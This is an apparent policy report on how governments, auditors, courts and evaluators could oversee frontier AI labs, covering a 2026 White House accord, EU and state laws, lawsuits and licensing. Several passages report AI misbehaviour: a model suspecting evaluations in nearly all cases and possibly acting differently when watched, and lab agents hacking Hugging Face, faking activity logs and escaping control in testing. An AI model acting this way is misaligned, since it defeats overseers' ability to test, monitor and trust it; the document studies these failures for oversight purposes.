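The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta increased pressure on the US government to act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company is listed as SpaceX in some accounts and xAI in others.

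The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) details in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
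| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
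| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors; make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Under the accord, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. As Stan pointed out, the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It also names no auditors. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will help decide what counts as passing. Some outside work exists, including a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC published with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White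 House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

The accord states no penalty for noncompliance, so in Becker's comparison, the auditors may raise the chance of detection, but the fine is zero. A company that ignores the accord risks only damage to its reputation and a quarrel with the White House. The task force has tried to make the risk of a quarrel sound serious. When it began work in October, it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

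The administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' record of policing themselves. He argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them, and that federal agencies such as the FBI would catch people who misused them. His adviser David Sacks said existing law would punish negligent companies. Zuckerberg more modestly described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, and said it would give the public confidence that the technology worked as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

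Critics replied that liability law applies only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks.

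Zuckerberg's argument seems the strongest on the administration's side. Six rivals agreed within a day to outside audits that some of them had never had, while Congress had failed to pass a law. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump's point about complexity is harder to reconcile with the document he signed, since the accord depends on outsiders who can understand the models well enough to check them. Khanna's proposal would address a gap in the accord. An auditor who finds a serious failure reports it to the board committee and has no other recourse under the accord if the committee does nothing.

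### Are evaluators like bank examiners?

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators and noted that banks sometimes have regulatory supervisors working alongside their staff. The comparison is accurate about access, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round.

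The examiners have much more authority than METR. They can demand a bank's records by law, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agency can order a bank to end an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, another bank regulator, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it repaired its internal controls. The restriction lasted until 2025. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. If it found a dangerous flaw the day before a release, it could warn the company and later publish its findings, subject to redactions, but it could not delay the release.

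Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison for this reason, and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges also suspects that presenting METR as a check is an attempt to evade oversight. METR's November assessment, published seven weeks later, counts against that suspicion, because Anthropic had little to gain from a public complaint about its wording and redactions. But the basic objection about authority stands. METR made a similar point about its own role in an older Alignment Forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which explained that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

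METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. US rules keep most bank examination findings confidential, so the public may learn of a bank's problems only when the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails.

Legal authority also does little good if nobody uses it in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An AI regulator with embedded examiners could make the same mistake, and it could have less time to act, because a developer can release a finished model much faster than most banks fail.

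### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to overlook the client's faults. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a board to inspect audits. Companies still pay for their own audits. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result for a profession with detailed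 standards and decades of practice, which AI auditors lack.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives more direct evidence about payment, from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of rechecks. The factories also faced a state regulator that could shut them down, so the audits probably had more influence than they would under the White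 House Accord.

Who pays the auditor may therefore matter less than who chooses it. National banks pay fees that fund the Comptroller's office, but a bank cannot choose its examiner or dismiss one who is too strict. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Having the auditor report to a board committee offers some protection, as it does in financial auditing, if the committee is really independent of the chief executive.

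Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR also has other funding, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it depends on Anthropic for access, which may influence an evaluator as much as a fee does.

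In 2025 Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's Claude models and to build services on them for its clients. Accenture is large enough not to need the income from any one supplier, but it now evaluates a company whose products it helps to sell. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to stop accounting firms from combining similar roles.

Security concerns also limit evaluators' independence. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Every outsider with employee-like access adds another route to a lab's secrets, so labs have a legitimate reason to limit access, though they can also use security as an excuse.

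### When the model suspects a test

Even an independent evaluator with full access needs tests that measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, and it is becoming harder to assume that tests do this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

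If a model suspects a test in almost every evaluation, evaluators have few examples of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. The suspicion may not change its behavior, but a good score could come from either a safe model or one that is careful only when it believes someone is checking. This makes an enforcer more likely to clear a lab whose model is dangerous.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road. An AI system could also behave differently when it detects a test, even if no engineer intended it to, and the cue it detects may be hard to find and remove.

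Evaluators could examine what models do in real work by reading records of their use inside the lab and reports of incidents. Only someone with access to the company's systems can do that, which makes embedded evaluators more useful than visitors who run a fixed set of tests. But even embedded evaluators cannot tell from records of past use how a new model will behave with tools or permissions that nobody has yet given it.

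## What can regulators and courts force a private lab to do?

Regulators and courts can act without a lab's invitation, unlike outside evaluators. Laws on frontier models are in force in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the EU's law expressly lets a regulator take a model off the market, and the regulator has not publicly used this power.

### The three laws

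The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules.

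The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. But a company does not need the Commission's approval to release one, so officials would have to spot a danger and act on it while the launch went ahead.

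In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. It left the dates for general-purpose models' duties unchanged, although models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, is a lighter law. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, these developers must:

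- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The law leaves developers to set their own safety standards. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "simply requires developers to explain" how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A lab that finds one of its rules inconvenient can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state can then enforce only the new rule.

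New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is still tougher in some respects, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and requiring large ones to pay towards the cost of oversight (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it could tighten the requirements without waiting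 for the legislature.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a framework and follow it, publish risk summaries, report critical incidents | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
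| Trigger for the heavier duties | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
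| Power to stop a release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None expressly | None expressly |

Both American laws are weaker than their earlier versions. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An early draft of SB 53 brought back the audits, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law left them out. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. In New York, amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More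 Closely with California*.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. This lobbying may have an effect similar to regulatory capture, since even an independent attorney general cannot collect larger penalties than the law allows. It was not capture in the strict sense, because there was no regulator yet.

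### Can Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to find the law unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law, or Congress to pass a statute that displaces it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

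The order does not seem to have stopped the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that, like California's SB 53, rely on published safety frameworks. SB 53 also allows California to let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict.

Congress has several proposals for regulating AI but has not passed a comprehensive law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

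### What regulators have done so far

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine under the EU's model rules or SB 53, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. So far, regulators have mostly sent requests for information.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mills, who gives a slightly later date, writes that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer.

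A harder case followed in October, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked other companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental OpenAI models. If that exclusion applies, the strongest of the three laws does not cover a lab's most capable models while they exist only inside the lab.

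In California, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the same attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Shortly before passing the bill, the legislature narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm.

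The fourth kind does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs while taking a test of hacking, not deception, so there is at least an argument that OpenAI had to report the attack. The state read the law differently, and no court has ruled on it.

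The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times during 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). In its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

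OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. This might be a good answer for hacking and weapons, which both frameworks cover, but it is less convincing for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 requires a developer to carry out the assessments in its framework and to publish summaries of them. OpenAI seems to have broken the first duty if it never assessed loss of control, and the second if it did so without publishing a summary. California has not announced a penalty over the allegations.

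The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a first step that produces evidence by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices and having government check their claims. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had to publish a framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A volunteer can easily find a missing page in a public document, but not a badly run test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

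### How much would the largest fine hurt?

The deterrence formula from the start of the report gives a way to compare these penalties. According to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Half of that, $50 billion a year or about $137 million a day, is a reasonable round figure for one leading lab.

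Suppose again that the lab can gain $400 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model two months early. The chance of detection needed to cancel that gain is $400 million divided by the fine.

| Law | Largest fine | Time the lab needs to earn it | Chance of detection that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 27% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | None is high enough |
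| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | None is high enough |

Under SB 53, a lab that is certain to get caught still comes out $399 million ahead. The state would have to prove 400 separate violations to cancel the gain. The law's wording might allow a count that high, because nobody has established whether a violation means one model, one missing assessment or one day of delay. In the Midas Project's case, three models with four missing ratings each might make twelve violations and a $12 million fine, which the lab would earn in about two hours. The Schatz–Warner bill would make little difference. A 60-day breach would cost $15 million, and a single violation would have to continue for more than four years to reach $400 million.

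The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but the table overstates its deterrent effect. The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, and the leading labs are growing fast. If the lab's revenue was only a third as large last year, the maximum falls to about $500 million, and the chance of detection has to reach 80% for the expected fine to match the gain. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, so it may rarely impose the maximum. The $400 million gain is itself a cautious guess, equal to less than 5% of the lab's revenue over two months. If an early release raised revenue over those months by 18%, the gain would exceed even the full $1.5 billion fine.

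The Commission's power to restrict a model is probably a stronger deterrent than its fines. If a fifth of the lab's revenue came from Europe (an invented share), losing all of those sales for two months would cost about $1.7 billion. Unlike a fine, a restriction would also keep the model away from European customers while the Commission investigated. But officials may be reluctant to act because Europeans would lose a useful product in the meantime.

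Penalties under the American laws may still work in other ways. A finding that a lab broke its own safety rules could embarrass it, worry its business customers and help anyone who later sues it. These effects are hard to measure, and a lab with a popular product might easily survive them.

### Suing under older laws

A court can hold an AI company responsible even if no law specifically covers frontier models. In a liability suit, the plaintiff argues that the company broke a general legal duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care or to tell customers the truth. If the court agrees, it can award money and, in some cases, take away profits or order the company to change its conduct. State attorneys general can bring such suits on behalf of the public, often without having to prove what each victim lost.

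Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's office also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable, which is unusual. Personal liability could deter more effectively than fining the company, because shareholders bear the fine and the executive who made the decision may lose nothing.

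Attorneys general of eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults with ChatGPT, which they say gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the product.

These cases concern everyday chatbot use, not catastrophic risk, but they show how general laws can produce larger penalties than SB 53. If a Florida court counted each misled customer as a violation, the penalty for misleading 40,000 customers could reach $400 million. The state would first have to prove the deception, and a judge may well refuse to count violations that way.

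California's suit of 16 November relates more closely to the safety of frontier models. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes.

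The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in a flawed environment. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, misled the public about its precautions, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices.

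OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards. The complaint about unfair treatment has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but it would not excuse OpenAI if a court found that its safety statements were false.

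If California wins, the case will show that promises in a lab's safety policy can bind it even where no AI law applies. The case has already produced some information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had investigated the attack earlier with OpenAI's permission, but Mission Local reported that they had agreed to cover only 18 days and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A court can order a company to hand over documents on what that investigation left out.

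Even so, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A company can contest subpoenas for months. A coalition of attorneys general has separately demanded more openness about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but such a letter is not legally binding.

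Lawsuits are also slow. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint under California nuisance law in 2000. The public side won at trial, and an appeal court upheld most of its legal theory in 2017, but the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. A preliminary injunction could come much faster if a judge is willing to decide what a safe testing environment looks like before hearing all the evidence. The order would also need to be precise, because "use adequate safeguards" is as hard to enforce in an injunction as in a company policy.

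Taking back a lab's profits from a breach may not be enough to deter it, because the lab may not be caught. If a lab gains $400 million from a breach, faces a 20% chance of detection and only has to return the money when caught, it can still expect to keep $320 million. The court must also impose a penalty large enough to remove that expected gain.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a government permit to train or release a frontier model. Altman proposed a similar system to the US Senate in May 2023, in which an agency would license work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away.

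Licensing is attractive because labs would no longer gain by skipping required tests. Today, a lab that skips one can release its model unless someone finds out. If it needed the test results to obtain a licence, skipping the test would only delay its own product. The developer would also have to show that the model is safe, so the regulator would not have to prove it dangerous. Inspectors would still need to catch false results and unlicensed training runs.

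The main objection is that the agency might not understand what it was licensing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers, and for decades it has delegated much of that work to the manufacturers' employees. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software involved. The FAA was poorly placed to notice because it relied on Boeing for expertise.

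Licensing could still work despite this example. Commercial flying is very safe, and the agency kept the 737 MAX on the ground in the United States for 20 months after the second crash. But AI would be harder to license, because engineers understand far more about why aircraft fail than about why models misbehave, and a regulator cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Reviews could also be too slow. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November.

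Governments would also have to hire from a very small pool. Of the writers and advisers listed in *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Movement in both directions can spread knowledge, and there is no sign that any of these people acted improperly. Still, an official who may want a job at a lab next year has a reason to avoid confronting it. New York's charge on developers could help pay for higher salaries, although no state is likely to match what the labs offer.

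### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for frontier labs with some features of licensing. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block a risky training run. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

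Under the plan, embedded evaluators would have a legal right of access, and an authority could act on their findings. The plan also covers models inside the lab, for which SB 53 provides only confidential summaries. The waiting period looks hardest to enforce. Somebody would have to define "much stronger", and Anthropic has already had to revise its own definition of a doubling in AI progress twice in one year. An inspector would then have to show that researchers had used the new model for capabilities work during the wait, not just safety testing.

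Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. One version of this complaint is that expensive rules protect large companies from small rivals. That is a weak objection to a law that covers only frontier labs, whose compliance costs would be small compared with the cost of a training run, though the law might deter a company about to join them. A more plausible version is that Anthropic and its peers would supply the tests, train the evaluators and eventually provide some of the regulator's staff, so that the agency came to see risk as they do. What happened to SB 53's penalties suggests that companies can also weaken a law by lobbying against it, and leaving them unregulated would not reduce their influence.

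Companies' positions on regulation can change. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That October, state legislators questioned AI executives and called for a wider set of rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). A company may ask for regulation because it wants safer competitors, expects a law anyway, or hopes to write the details. Legislators can accept its support and still decide the details themselves.

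### Private regulators with a public licence

Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a way to avoid the staffing problem. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models.

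Private bodies could pay higher salaries than a ministry and update their tests more quickly. If several competed, a developer could leave one that was slow or incompetent, but it could also leave one for being strict. Credit-rating agencies worked in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. US regulators gave their ratings official status, but the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies. Moody's later downgraded most of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

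The government could discourage this by withdrawing a lax body's authorisation, but to do so in time it would need staff who could tell a good safety test from a poor one. The state would therefore need fewer experts under the proposal, but it would still need some. Assigning a certifier to each developer, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories, would probably be safer, though it would give up some of the competition that Ball wants.

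The liability shield is the more serious drawback. Under current American law, suits by states and victims threaten a lab with far larger losses than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Ball's plan would remove part of that threat for labs that get certified. A shield against suits over customers' misuse would presumably still let California sue over the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own testing. But it could block a suit by the victims of a customer who used a certified model to build a weapon, unless the law withdrew the shield from a developer that had hidden evidence or ignored the certifier's warnings.

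## Can a government control labs it does not own?

Besides AI laws, governments have older powers over companies that matter to national security. They can order companies to produce goods, set purchasing terms, ban a supplier, restrict exports and place staff on a company's premises. In 2026 the US government used two of these powers against Anthropic, and threatened to use a third, to get the company to remove restrictions on its model.

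### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gradually take control of frontier AI through contracts, orders and rules, while leaving the labs in private hands. They called this soft nationalization. Others expected a new Manhattan Project that would merge the labs into a single government programme.

Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons to doubt a takeover. Officials would fear slowing the innovation that kept the United States ahead of China. The companies were also enormous, and their AI research was closely tied to the rest of their business. Nvidia alone, which makes most of the chips, was then worth about $3 trillion. Above all, the government could probably get what it wanted from milder measures. Legal precedent also gives reason to doubt a takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could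 not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

Their list has thirteen sets of measures, which fall into four broad areas. Each runs from ordinary regulation to something close to ownership.

| Area | Mild measure | Severe measure |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A permanent government liaison inside the lab | Moving the lab's main teams into a federal agency |
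| Operations | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a certain size |
| Security | Required cybersecurity practices | Government employment of key researchers |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A full purchase of the company |

One reader objected that most American industries face monitoring and inspections, and nobody calls that nationalization. The two researchers agreed that the word poorly describes the mildest forms of government control. The motive they assumed is a more serious problem for safety. They expected the US government to seek military and technological advantage, and not to slow the labs unless China agreed to do the same. A government with that aim might enforce strict rules against theft and weak rules on testing.

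The Cairo Review argued in 2026 that soft nationalization was already under way. It expected American labs to become like defence contractors, privately owned but subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. It also noted that President Trump had shown interest in government stakes in the leading labs, after his administration took one in the chipmaker Intel.

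### What the strongest powers can order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an agency place a "rated order", which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. It also lets an agency demand information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden used the information power to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Critics objected that Congress had meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for permanent supervision of a technology. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, before any court had settled whether the Act allowed this use.

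A rated order is simplest for a product that already exists. A lab that sells a model to businesses could hardly refuse to supply the army first. An agency's power to make the lab retrain the model without its safeguards is much less clear. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. A lab would argue that its usage limits are regular terms and that an unrestricted model is an item it does not supply. The government could point to General Motors, which it ordered to make ventilators in 2020, but GM was already preparing to make them and did not fight the order.

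**Procurement terms.** An agency can write almost any lawful condition into a contract, and a company that signs must comply. Contracts could therefore be a good way to impose safety standards on models the government buys. The military, for example, already had each new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, tested before approving it for operations. But a company can refuse to sign, and an agency may not punish it for its public opinions. Courts disagree about when a penalty for refusing a term becomes a penalty for speech.

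**Supply-chain designations** let a department exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Congress authorized them in a 2010 law, worried that hostile powers could tamper with imported technology, and passed a broader law in 2018. It is disputed whether these laws cover an American company that openly restricts how customers use its product.

**Export controls.** The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Such a rule could block a worldwide launch. But someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, so it is unclear whether the company has exported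 anything. Software may also count as protected speech. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption code did, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

**On-site staff.** Government employees work inside defence companies' facilities to monitor production, quality and compliance, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Their authority comes mainly from the contract, so at an AI lab they could monitor what the government was buying but not the lab's consumer products. The government would probably need a new law to inspect a lab that had no contract. The Supreme Court has generally required a warrant when a business objects to an inspection, with an exception for closely regulated industries. It is not yet clear whether AI would count as one.

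None of these powers clearly authorizes the government to stop an unsafe public release. When it restricted access to Fable 5 in 2026, the government gave Anthropic no details of the flaw it was worried about. The Cairo Review describes intelligence agencies, White House officials, cloud providers and labs apparently improvising the decision.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most of what follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

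American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for work it did not allow ordinary customers to do, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

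That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

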